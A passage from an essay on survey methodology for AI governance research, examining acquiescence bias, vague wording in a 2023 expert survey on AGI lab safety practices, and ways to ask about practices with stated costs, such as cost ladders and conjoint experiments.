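If only one person in 51 did not agree, nearly everyone other than the yea-sayers must have agreed too. Even if a, the share of yea-sayers, were 42%, support for audits among the rest would be about 97%. The correction matters much more for the unpopular practices, which would have less support than they appear to.

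Weaker forms of the bias are harder to rule out. A specialist might agree by default only when no objection comes to mind. Notifying competitors raises obvious objections, including the antitrust concerns about cooperation between labs that participants mentioned at the survey's accompanying workshop. The same person could reject that proposal and then agree with the next five without thinking about them. Suppose that 70% of specialists firmly support audits, 2% don't, and 28% have never considered them but agree because they sound sensible. The survey would show 98% agreement, and the 42% limit would not apply to this kind of bias.

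The bias could also make answers stronger, turning "neither agree nor disagree" into "somewhat agree", or "somewhat agree" into "strongly agree". On audits, 43 people strongly agreed and 7 somewhat agreed. If people who agree by default choose the milder answer, there were at most seven of them. But a hurried respondent could instead tick "strongly agree" for every statement, so there may have been more.

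Deference seems the least likely explanation, because the respondents were leading experts answering researchers in their own field, with no obvious gap in status. Politeness is more plausible, since the authors had probably favoured people they knew when choosing respondents, but the answers were anonymous. Satisficing is the most plausible, because the median respondent spent only 11 minutes on the survey.

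There is some evidence that respondents didn't simply agree with every statement, though. A quarter of the panel answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, and 7 people did so about information security standards, so at least some specialists admitted ignorance when they could have just agreed. Offering that answer is sensible, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. On the better panel used by Cruz and colleagues, reversing a statement had the strongest effect when "Not sure" was among the options.

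In a short survey, the two versions of a statement have to go to different people. If a researcher asked each specialist both versions and counted the people who contradicted themselves, respondents who remembered their first answer would keep the second consistent with it. Saris and colleagues cite research suggesting that people need at least 20 minutes between related questions to forget their first answer, nearly twice as long as the typical specialist spent on the entire questionnaire.

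### Rewriting an audit statement

The original statement was "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." To rewrite it, the designer first has to decide what the answers should measure. "Should commission" could be about how important audits are, how early they should happen or how many models they should cover. Coverage is a good choice because a lab would have to settle it before hiring an auditor. The question could then be:

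*Before which deployments of powerful models should an AGI lab commission a third-party audit?*

- None
- Only models for which the lab's own tests raise a serious concern
- Those models, and any model much more capable than the lab's previous ones
- Every new model
- Every new model and every significant update to a deployed model
- I don't know

The first five answers are ordered from the least auditing to the most, and a reasonable person could hold any of them. Someone who chose any of the last four could have agreed with the original statement, so a panel with 98% agreement might all choose "every new model" or be split among all four. The 2023 results give some reason to expect a split, because 7 of 51 people disagreed with a related statement that labs should treat a significant update like a new model and repeat the risk assessment.

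The new question no longer prompts respondents to agree, but those who want to look responsible can still choose the most demanding answer. The order of the answers may also matter, since Dykema and colleagues found that, for some item-specific questions, people were more likely to choose the options listed last. Half of the respondents should therefore see the five substantive answers in reverse order, with "I don't know" at the end in both versions.

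The results could not be compared with the 98% from 2023, since no single answer corresponds to "somewhat agree". A team that wants to follow the trend can give the old statement to a random half of the sample and the new question to the other half. In a panel of about 50, that leaves about 25 people per version, so most teams would do better to give up the trend and ask everyone the new question.

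## Wording a practice precisely enough to be rejected

Reducing respondents' habit of agreeing doesn't help much if they interpret the same statement differently. One specialist may read "extensive measures" to assess risk as a week of internal tests, and another as a six-month study by outsiders. Both can honestly choose "strongly agree", and they may not notice the difference until they try to write a rule together.

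### How vague wording produces agreement

Suppose that 50 specialists consider two kinds of audit, a short check of the finished model and a long inspection of the company's internal records. Twenty accept only the short check, 15 accept only the long inspection, 14 accept either and one accepts neither. If the survey asks only about "audits" and each specialist who accepts at least one kind imagines that kind, 49 people (98%) will agree. If it asks about the short check, 34 (68%) will agree. If it asks about the long inspection, 29 (58%) will.

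Vagueness can also lower agreement. People who fear that the worst version will be adopted may agree only if they could accept every version, and only 14 of the 50 (28%) could. The same opinions can therefore produce anything from 28% to 98% agreement. Words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "sufficiently" move the result towards the top of that range, because people can regard any restriction they dislike as not appropriate, and hardly anyone would claim that labs should take inadequate measures against espionage.

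Even familiar words vary in meaning more than a survey designer might expect. Tom W. Smith, a survey researcher at the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago, described research in which people took "big government" to mean the welfare state, corporatism, federal control or bureaucracy. People also understood "confidence" in four ways, including trust and competence.

AI polling has had its own example of vague wording since 2017, when the Eurobarometer, the EU's public opinion survey, asked Europeans whether AI and robots need careful management. In early 2023, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, in *Preliminary Survey Results*, put a version about AI alone to 13,350 members of the public in Europe and the United States, and 91% agreed. Someone who wants the government to license every model can agree with that, and so can someone who wants companies to manage themselves. Dreksler and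 colleagues concede in a footnote that the question invites consent, but argue that changes over time are still informative if the wording stays the same. This is fair, since constant vagueness can't explain why the share of Americans who "totally agree" rose from 52% in 2018 to 71% in 2023.

The 2018 figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), a survey that randomly varied whether the statement was about AI, robots or both. The appendix, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports no significant difference between the versions among the 2,000 respondents. Perhaps the public sees little difference between AI and robots, or people were mostly agreeing with "careful management". A survey designer could find out by replacing AI in the statement with something unrelated, such as bridges or school meals.

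Agreement usually falls once a question names who should act. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup poll in which 97% of US adults wanted rules for AI safety and security. But only 54% said the government should write them, 53% that companies should do so together, and 16% that each company should write its own. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently choose several answers, and the 46% who didn't choose the government didn't necessarily object to government rules.

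Comparisons between polls are less reliable. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites a 2022 poll in which 82% of US adults supported government regulation of AI. In its own April 2023 poll, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI roughly as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The 12-point gap may have nothing to do with the wording, including the mention of an agency, because two pollsters can differ by more than that on nearly the same question. Monmouth University asked a question very similar to Rethink Priorities' in January 2023 and found only 55% in favour, 15 points lower.

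*Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (Prothro and Grigg, 1960) found a much larger drop in interviews with registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7% and 98.0% agreed with general principles, for instance that the minority should be free to criticize majority decisions. Agreement didn't reach 90% on any of ten specific applications, such as letting a Communist give a speech in favour of communism.

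Some of that drop may have other causes. On six of the ten applications, agreeing was the undemocratic answer, so people who agree with any statement would have made the voters look less democratic. This tendency can't explain the whole drop, because most voters in both cities also rejected a doctors' association's right to organize its members to vote as a bloc, where agreeing was the democratic answer. The applications also involved unpopular groups, which a statement about audits would not. Femia's *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed* (1979) disputed the study's theory and evidence.

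Answers to specific questions don't always predict behaviour better than answers to general ones. In Tallahassee, 42% of respondents said that a Black candidate should not be allowed to run for mayor, yet one had campaigned there a few months earlier and white residents had made no effort to stop him.

### What the 2023 statements leave open

The 50 statements in the 2023 survey of specialists leave four kinds of detail to the reader.

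| Left open | Wording in the statements | Two readings that could both earn "strongly agree" |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts or judges | "appropriate state actors", "independent researchers" | An intelligence agency, or a consumer regulator |
| What triggers the practice | "powerful models", "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", "above a certain size" | Every new chatbot, or only a model that could help to build a weapon |
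| How much is enough | "extensive measures", "adequate measures", "rigorous background checks" | A two-day checklist, or a six-month study |
| By when | "eventually", or no date at all | This year, or once AGI is close |

The statements are most often vague about when a practice applies. Fifteen of them, including four of the five with the highest mean agreement, apply to "powerful" models, but the survey didn't define "powerful". Amounts are nearly as vague, as in the statement that "a significant fraction" of staff should work on safety. Apart from the names of technical standards, the only number in the list is in the statement that at least two people should make critical decisions.

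Not every vague phrase raised agreement. Schuett and colleagues deliberately left open which state actor should register large training runs, and they speculated that uncertainty about this explained the statement's fairly low mean of 1.06. But the statement on reporting accidents and near misses also refers to "appropriate state actors", and its mean was 1.72, so the phrase alone can't have put respondents off very much. Perhaps respondents liked incident reporting more, or were reassured by that statement's mention of other labs and its example of an incident database.

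A demanding benchmark doesn't guarantee rejection either. Of the 51 specialists, 45 agreed that labs' information security should eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies, though the word "eventually" may have made the statement easier to accept.

### Comparing statements within the survey

Comparing a general statement with narrower ones on the same subject is the closest thing to a test of wording in the 2023 data. All 51 respondents rated the six statements below.

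| Labs should… | Mean | Strongly agree | Disagree | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| set appropriate safety restrictions | 1.80 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| deploy powerful models in stages | 1.33 | 25 | 2 | 0 |
| not open-source powerful models unless shown to be safe | 1.25 | 29 | 7 | 0 |
| strongly consider giving access only through an API | 1.19 | 23 | 4 | 4 |
| comply with information security standards | 1.48 | 31 | 3 | 7 |
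| adopt an enterprise risk management framework | 1.00 | 14 | 3 | 13 |

An API (application programming interface) lets customers use a model that stays on the lab's own computers. API access, staged deployment and limits on open-sourcing all restrict who can use a model, which is the general statement's first example of a safety restriction. Nobody disagreed with the general statement and only one person was neutral, so at least six of the seven people who disagreed with the statement on open-sourcing must have agreed that labs should set appropriate restrictions. They apparently didn't consider limits on open-sourcing appropriate.

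Vague wording would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that wording was the cause. The statements also differ in substance, and a specialist may think that restrictions are essential and staged deployment only moderately useful. Schuett and colleagues even suggested the opposite, that the three narrower statements did worse because they were still too general. The right way to deploy a model depends on circumstances that the statements left out. The API statement is also softer than the others because labs need only "strongly consider" the practice, but stricter because it allows no other form of access.

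The statements in the last two rows have similar wording. Both name two frameworks as examples and add that labs should tailor them to AGI, yet their means differ by 0.48. The general statement on safety restrictions scored 0.47 to 0.61 higher than the three narrower ones. If substance and familiarity alone can produce a gap of half a point, they could also account for most of the other gaps.

Only a split-ballot experiment comparing a general and a precise version of the same practice would show whether precise wording lowers agreement. A panel of 50 could reliably detect only a large effect. If 24 of 25 people agreed with the general version, agreement with the precise one would have to fall to 18 of 25 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

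### Whether vagueness was "a feature, not a bug"

Schuett and colleagues deliberately chose abstract wording, and there is a good case for it. A precise statement combines a principle with several details, so a person who rejects it may object only to a detail. In spring 2023, specialists were still asking what a sound auditing system would look like, so agreeing with a precise statement would have meant endorsing a guess. Responses to general statements can show which practices have enough support to be worth developing, and relevant experts can then work out the details in longer discussions than a survey allows.

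If this defence is right, we should expect somebody to do the detailed work later, and agreement to survive it. That work has begun for audits. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and describe the top two as not yet feasible. Noemi Dreksler and Markus Anderljung worked on both this paper and the 2023 survey.

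It is much less clear whether people would still agree if asked about a specific level. All four levels are third-party audits, so someone who strongly agreed with such audits in 2023 could support the first level and oppose the second. The paper has 48 authors, but it cautions that authorship does not imply endorsing every claim, so the author list doesn't show that all 48 support its recommendations.

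Company policies can also be worded vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that promises outside stress tests of its safeguards "if we deem that a deployment warrants" them and if high-quality testing is available. The evaluation notes that such testing appears optional, and the company could keep this promise without commissioning a test. The company's managers could still sincerely agree that labs should use outside testers.

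The defence therefore holds when the survey is used to decide which practices deserve more work, but it doesn't justify citing the 98% as support for a particular audit rule. The survey could have partly served both purposes by adding precise versions of three or four statements.

### Rewriting three statements

A precise statement needs an amount, a deadline and a trigger that an outsider could check. The numbers below are illustrations, and survey designers should take real ones from current proposals.

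The original statement on risk assessment called for "extensive measures" before a lab deploys powerful models. A version that people could reject is:

*From January 2028, a lab should spend at least 30 days assessing a model's risks before releasing it, if it used more computing power to train that model than any earlier one.*

A reasonable specialist might object that computing power is a poor guide to danger, because a smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one.

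The original statement on pausing was "AGI labs should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected." It is close to being true by definition, since capabilities that did not justify a pause would not be "sufficiently" dangerous. It also doesn't specify whether the lab should stop one training run or all of them. A precise version is:

*From July 2027, if a model breaks out of its test environment during training, the lab should stop that training run within 24 hours and keep it stopped for at least 30 days.*

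Some people will find 30 days excessive for a minor breakout, and others will want the run to stay stopped until the lab understands what happened.

For audits, the main thing to specify is what the auditors may see. Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews among the things auditors may need. One possible statement is:

*From January 2028, a lab should give outside auditors four weeks' access to the internals, training records and safety staff behind its most capable model before releasing that model to the public.*

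A specialist could support audits and still reject this one, for example because wider access to a model's internals makes theft easier.

If the designer has no good reason to choose four weeks over two or eight, an item-specific question offering several durations is better than a statement with an arbitrary number.

### Pretesting the new wording

A statement that seems precise to its author may still mean different things to different readers. The standard check is a cognitive interview, in which a person answers a draft question and explains how they understood it. The interviewer usually asks follow-up questions, known as probes, which can also prompt people to agree.

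Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, showed this in an experiment with members of the public in Chicago, most of them Latino. They randomly assigned people to two kinds of interview about a draft questionnaire and analysed 67 of the interviews. In 41 of these, the interviewer asked whether the person had read a question in a particular way, which the researchers had chosen because it was unlikely. For example, after a question about being judged by one's own actions, the interviewer asked whether the person had thought mainly of strangers' judgments. In the other 26, the interviewer asked an open question, such as who the person had pictured doing the judging.

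People confirmed the unlikely reading, fully or in part, in 45.2% of their answers to direct probes. Conrad and colleagues compare this with the 9.6% of answers to open probes in which people volunteered only that reading. But people mentioned it along with other readings in another 13.2% of answers to open probes, so the comparable figure is 22.8%. The direct probes therefore roughly doubled the rate. That is less than the four- or fivefold increase in the paper's summaries, but still enough to mislead a survey designer.

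The effect depended heavily on education. Among people without a bachelor's degree, 53% of answers to direct probes confirmed the unlikely reading, compared with 21% for open probes. Among graduates, the figures were 31% and 26%. Specialists in AI safety might therefore be fairly resistant to the effect, although the experiment included few graduates and didn't ask them about their own field.

Open probes are still the safer choice, and they require nothing extra. For the pause statement, an interviewer could ask "What would the lab have to stop doing?" and "What kind of event did you have in mind?" The interviewer should avoid asking "Did you take this to mean all training at the company?" unless the person has already hinted at that reading.

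A draft statement needs more work if two people agree with it but describe practices that a lab could not treat as the same. A less clear sign is that nobody can think of a serious objection, which suggests that the statement is still too vague or too obvious to be worth asking about. Because the field is small and anyone who helps revise a statement is no longer a fresh respondent, designers should interview junior specialists or people just outside the panel.

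### What precision costs

Precise wording can increase the number of people who answer "I don't know". In 2023, the two compulsory statements with the most such answers were on enterprise risk management and security standards, and both named frameworks as examples. Schuett and colleagues thought the examples may have been too specific. A one-sentence description of each framework might have helped. But some of these answers are useful, because people who have never heard of a framework have no opinion on whether labs should adopt it. It helps to split "I don't know" into two answers, "I don't know this practice well enough" and "I support it but don't know whether these details are right".

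Precision can also hide support for a principle. Suppose everyone supports risk assessments, but a statement about them includes three details, each unacceptable to 15% of people independently of the other two. Agreement will then be 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%. A reader who took that figure as the level of support for risk assessments in general would badly underestimate it, just as a reader of the vague version could overestimate support for the specific practice.

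Some people may reject a 30-day pause as too long and others as too short. To tell them apart, survey designers should follow up with everyone who disagrees and ask whether the statement is too strict, is too weak, has the wrong trigger, or describes something labs shouldn't do at all. The designers can then tell whether to change a number or drop the practice.

Longer statements also take more time to read. The three rewritten ones have about 30 words each, compared with 12 or 13 in the original statements on audits and pausing, and respondents have to weigh several details instead of one idea. A panel that rated about 45 statements in 11 minutes could not rate as many of these in that time, so the designer has to cut the list or use precise wording only for the practices closest to becoming rules.

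## Asking whether support survives a stated cost

People can agree with even a precise statement without considering the drawbacks. A specialist who agrees that outside auditors should get four weeks' access to a model hasn't said what should happen if those weeks let a rival release first, or if the auditors' questions take the safety team away from other work. A conditional question asks for a judgement under a stated condition, such as a drawback of the practice. It is the obvious way to address the Unjournal evaluator's complaint that nobody had to weigh a delayed release.

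### Why approval is not willingness to pay

We can think of each respondent as having a limit, the longest delay at which they would still want the audit. If a statement mentions no delay, everyone who wants an audit at all will agree with it. Someone who would wait only a week and someone who would wait two years can both choose "strongly agree". If 98% agree, we learn that 2% don't want the audit even without a delay, but we learn nothing about the limits of the rest.

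Even that reading is a little generous, because leaving the cost out is different from saying it is zero. Respondents make their own assumptions about the cost, as they do with any vague wording.

Consumer research suggests that people's general attitudes reveal little about how much they would pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of preferences for AI agents, reports that people with more trust in AI had higher odds of being willing to pay something each month for such services (an odds ratio of 1.52). But among those who would pay, trust had no significant association with the amount. The study concerned products, not safety rules, so the parallel is loose.

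A survey can be presented as evidence about a tradeoff even when its questions don't include one. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) presents a survey of 6,961 members of the public in six countries as evidence on regulation versus innovation. But the agreement items it describes, such as the statement that the government should decide when AI is safe, don't mention any loss of innovation.

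### Adding "even if"

The simplest conditional question attaches one cost to one practice. In the Gallup poll in which 97% of US adults wanted rules for AI safety and security, 80% said the government should maintain such rules "even if" AI capabilities developed more slowly. Vigers and Lall report that 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. The poll rightly stated a cost for both options. But it didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep or how much slower they would accept, and "more slowly" could mean a delay of a week or a decade.

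Stating a cost doesn't make polls easier to compare. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that 62% of US voters in March 2025 wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", 18 points below Gallup's figure. Perhaps "strict" put some people off, or Gallup's "maintain" appealed to people who like things as they are. Change Research also sampled only voters, while Gallup sampled all adults.

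Conditional questions are most useful when people hold two aims that can conflict. In the same Change Research survey, 65% of voters thought trying to preserve the US lead over China in AI was worthwhile. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a later survey of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Two separate agree/disagree questions would have shown majority support for both safety and the lead, but not which one voters would prioritize.

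America's New Majority Project asked Americans the same question before and after having them consider the threat of China leading the world in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, while 50% still wanted limits. Repeating the question avoids the differences in wording that make most comparisons between polls unreliable. But respondents may have guessed why they were asked twice, and they had just considered an argument for only one side.

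"Even if" also has a slight push in it, since it makes continued support sound steadfast. A more neutral version states the cost first and then names both options:

*Suppose that an outside audit would delay the release of a lab's most capable model by three months. Should the lab commission the audit, or release the model without it?*

A bigger problem is that delay isn't a cost to everyone. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that 73% of US adults supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. Its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. Slower development may be part of why these people would support a safety practice. An AI safety specialist who thinks the field is moving too fast could likewise accept a six-month delay without giving up anything.

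Survey designers should therefore choose a cost that their own respondents would mind. For safety specialists, that could be staff taken from other safety research, a greater chance that someone steals the model, or a less careful competitor gaining ground. Designers can check their choice by asking respondents beforehand whether a three-month delay with no audit would be good, bad or neither.

### A ladder of rising costs

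A question that states one cost measures support only at that cost. To see how support changes with cost, a survey designer can ask about several costs in turn, as in this made-up example with two practices.

| Delay to release | Support for practice A | Support for practice B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| 1 month | 90% | 70% |
| 3 months | 65% | 35% |
| 6 months | 40% | 10% |

An agree/disagree survey would show 98% agreement for both practices. The ladder separates them by median tolerance, the delay that half of the respondents would accept. Support for practice A falls 25 points between three and six months, from 65% to 40%. It reaches 50% after falling 15 points, so by linear interpolation the median is 3 + (15/25) × 3, or 4.8 months. Support for practice B falls from 70% at one month to 35% at three, so its median is 1 + (20/35) × 2, or about 2.1 months.

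This calculation assumes that people's limits are spread evenly between the steps. They may well be uneven, because people like round numbers. Without that assumption, the data show only that the median for practice A lies between three and six months. In a random sample of 50 people, the 95% interval for support would run from about 51% to 77% at three months and from 28% to 54% at six, so the true median could be anywhere from just over three months to somewhat more than six.

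The average tolerance is harder to estimate, because 40% of respondents accepted the longest delay and their limits are unknown. If we treat the longest delay each person accepted as their limit, the average for practice A is at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.40 × 6, or 3.4 months. Adding a final step of a year or two would show whether some respondents have any limit at all.

Economists have long used lists of this kind to measure attitudes to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes Holt and Laury's list of ten choices between a safer lottery and a riskier one. The riskier lottery improves from line to line, and the point where a person switches to it shows how much money, on average, they would give up for more certainty. A person indifferent to risk would switch between the fourth and fifth lines, but 56–81% of participants, depending on the condition, were risk averse.

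A cost ladder is also designed to find a switching point, and its answers can be checked against each other. Anyone who refuses a one-month delay but accepts six months has either misread the question or regards delay as a benefit. The designer should count these answers and follow them up rather than delete them.

The order of the delays can affect the answers. Someone who has just accepted a delay of one month may accept three to be consistent, and someone who starts by refusing six may keep refusing shorter ones. Half of the respondents should therefore start with the longest delay and half with the shortest. Giving each person only one delay, chosen at random, avoids this problem, but with 50 specialists and four delays, only 12 or 13 people would be asked about each.

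### Attaching the strongest objection

A question can give the best argument against the practice instead of an amount. The AI Policy Institute did this in parts of its June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely US voters. The wording below comes from its *AI Toplines* (2026), which prints every question in full.

| Question | Format | Objection mentioned | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
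| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | Agree/disagree | None | 86% | 6% | 9% |
| Congress should ensure that the risk of losing control is addressed | Agree/disagree | None | 84% | 7% | 10% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | Agree/disagree | None | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | Single proposal | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% | 16% |
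| Formal safety review before release | Single proposal | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Testing by government experts | Single proposal | Slower development, too much government influence | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Guardrails or no regulation | Forced choice | None | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Safety review or a focus on opportunity | Forced choice | Innovating quickly, staying ahead of competitors | 69% | 19% | 12% |
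| Formal review or light-touch oversight | Forced choice | Red tape, slower innovation | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Required or voluntary review | Forced choice | None | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | Forced choice | Companies understand the technology best | 62% | 24% | 14% |

The gap between 82–86% agreement with the three statements and 59–71% support for the three proposals may not be entirely due to the objections. Hesitation doesn't explain all of it, because a gap remains when unsure voters are left out. Among those with an opinion, 91–93% agreed with the statements and 72–85% supported the proposals. Acquiescence doesn't explain much of the gap either. The voters came from Cint, the platform on which Cruz and colleagues measured average acquiescence of 11.7 points. If that figure applied here, support for the statements among voters who weren't acquiescing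 would still be about 80–84%.

But the questions also differed in content. A guaranteed off switch and testing by government experts would probably differ in popularity whatever the format. Support for two of the single proposals differed by 12 points even though the questions mentioned almost the same objections. Only the four questions on reviewing models before release come close to holding the content constant. Support was 65% when the question gave both sides' arguments, 65% in a choice between required and voluntary review with no arguments, and 68% and 69% in the other two choices. Mentioning red tape or slower innovation seems to have made little difference, perhaps because the questions didn't specify how much of either to expect. Isolating the effect of an objection would take a split-ballot experiment.

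Five more single proposals, which the institute doesn't count among its eight tests of support for federal oversight, drew 55–70% support. Shared international safety standards drew the least. In that question, opponents warned that China would continue without restrictions, which is a more concrete objection than "red tape". The lower support could reflect the stronger objection or simply the subject.

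The AI Policy Institute, which advocates for AI safety rules, says in its report that the central questions present regulation "with the counterargument attached". The toplines show otherwise for the most striking result, the 78% who chose guardrails over no regulation. The guardrails option said that AI would be stopped from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control, and it didn't mention expense or delay. The other option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users and mentioned no benefit. To its credit, the institute published the wording, so anyone can check this. It also concedes in its web summary that the size of the majority "depends on the question".

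In the survey's most useful experiment on tradeoffs, voters chose between banning new data centres from their community and allowing one there. When the data centre would have no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When it came with safeguards, 38% chose the identically worded ban, and the share who would allow a data centre rose from 21% to 47%.

Support for a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's fell even further. Voters preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred guardrails to a ban by 66% to 21%. So the first result can't mean that 63% of voters prefer a ban to every alternative.

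These results show that choosing a ban means giving up more when the alternative is better, even if nobody says anything bad about the ban itself. The comparison doesn't reveal which safeguard changed people's minds, since the data-centre package included security standards, transparency rules and retraining for workers. A survey question about audits should also vary the alternative, because support for audits by outsiders may be much higher when the alternative is no check at all than when it is a competent internal review.

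### Estimating harm with and without a measure

The questions so far state a cost and ask whether respondents still support the practice. Researchers can also ask how much harm respondents expect with the practice and without it. This suits specialists, who are better placed to estimate what a practice would achieve than to decide what society should give up for it.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues used this form in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 AI experts. Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of the others. From September to November 2025, the experts rated 24 risks, each person covering only those within their own expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic",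 covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments add no new AI-specific measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. In the first, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. In the second, it stayed above 10% for five, including the first three in this table.

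| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The drop from 18 risks to five depends on the cutoff, a 10% chance of catastrophe, which Saeri and colleagues call a reference level and not an objective threshold. A risk that fell from 10.5% to 9.5% would leave the list, while dangerous capabilities fell by about 10 points and stayed on it. All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

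The fall in all the estimates is also unsurprising, because the same people judged both scenarios and few would predict that sensible measures make things worse. The size of each reduction is more informative, though the largest may have occurred where there was most room to improve.

The study can't show what experts would give up for those reductions, because it had no question about the costs of mitigations. The term "cost-effective" also presupposes part of the answer, since a cost-effective measure is by definition worth its cost. Saeri and colleagues considered describing the effort as a percentage of GDP, but feared that people would anchor on a number whose practical meaning was unclear even to specialists. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined different policies. Leaving the policies unspecified was reasonable for a study about ranking risks, but a survey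 about safety practices has to name the measure.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that the experts' forecasts returned close to the baseline when they considered specific measures, including mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and safeguards on AI models.

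Researchers can combine such estimates with a dollar value from another source. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. Removing a 1.2-percentage-point annual risk of 100,000 deaths would save an average of 1,200 lives a year, worth $12 billion at that value. By this rough calculation, the measures would be worthwhile if they cost less than $12 billion a year. The calculation treats median forecasts as averages and ignores epidemics that kill more people, but it lets the specialists answer only questions about their own subject.

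### Finding a rate of exchange with random packages

In real decisions, safety and cost come with other things, such as who writes the rules. A conjoint experiment imitates this by asking respondents to choose between packages whose features vary at random. Because of the randomization, packages with outside audits have, on average, the same mix of other features as packages without them, so any difference beyond chance in how often people choose the two kinds is due to the audits.

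Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment with 14,239 members of the public in seven countries. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other two features.

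The 12-point gap understates how often respondents chose safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs, and the aim couldn't affect those choices. If the gap comes entirely from the other 57%, respondents favored safety in those pairs by 12/0.57, or about 21 points, which is roughly 61% to 39%. That is a clear preference, but much less lopsided than Gallup's 80% to 9%.

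This experiment still can't show how much innovation people would give up for safety, because innovation was a rival aim and not a cost with an amount. A rate of exchange requires a feature measured in months, money or staff. Suppose, in another made-up example, that adding an outside audit makes people 12 points more likely to choose a package, and that each month of delay makes them 4 points less likely. The audit is then worth 12/4, or three months of delay. The general formula is

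acceptable cost = effect of the practice ÷ effect of one unit of cost.

It works only if each extra month matters about equally. A designer can check this by including delays of one, three and six months and seeing whether their effects lie roughly on a straight line.

*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) comes closer to measuring a tradeoff between real costs and benefits. In a 2019 survey, 932 members of the public in five countries saw five pairs of algorithms and chose which one in each pair the government should prohibit. In the UK, collecting data without consent raised the chance of prohibition by 14 points, and creating jobs lowered it by 14, so on average new jobs cancelled out the privacy violation. In Germany the figures were 22 and 13 points, so jobs made up for only about 60% of it. The country samples were small, so these estimates could easily be fairly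 inaccurate.

Support can be weak when people are shown actual prices. *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (2022) reports a conjoint experiment on personal AI assistants with more than 1,000 people in Germany. Participants valued assistants that could explain their decisions, but minor costs cancelled out that advantage.

Averages from a conjoint experiment are easy to mistake for the share of respondents who favor a feature. Suppose that 40% of respondents always choose the package with an audit. The other 60% would slightly prefer no audit, but they decide mostly on other grounds and choose the audited package 45% of the time. Audited packages then win 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.45, or 67% of the pairs, even though most respondents would rather not have an audit. A separate question about the audit, with everything else held equal, would reveal that preference.

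These public results may also not apply to specialists. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. The experiment could be run on specialists, but the results would be imprecise. If 50 of them judged nine pairs each, the share of wins for a feature that differed in 57% of the pairs would have a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a strong preference, but it would give a poor estimate of the ratio between two effects.

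### Hypothetical answers, invented figures and rejected premises

Economists have met most of these difficulties in contingent valuation, a survey method for pricing things that have no market, such as an unspoiled coastline. The researcher describes a programme to protect the coastline and asks people what they would pay for it. The best-known weakness of the method is hypothetical bias, which means that people tend to promise more than they would really pay because nobody will collect the money.

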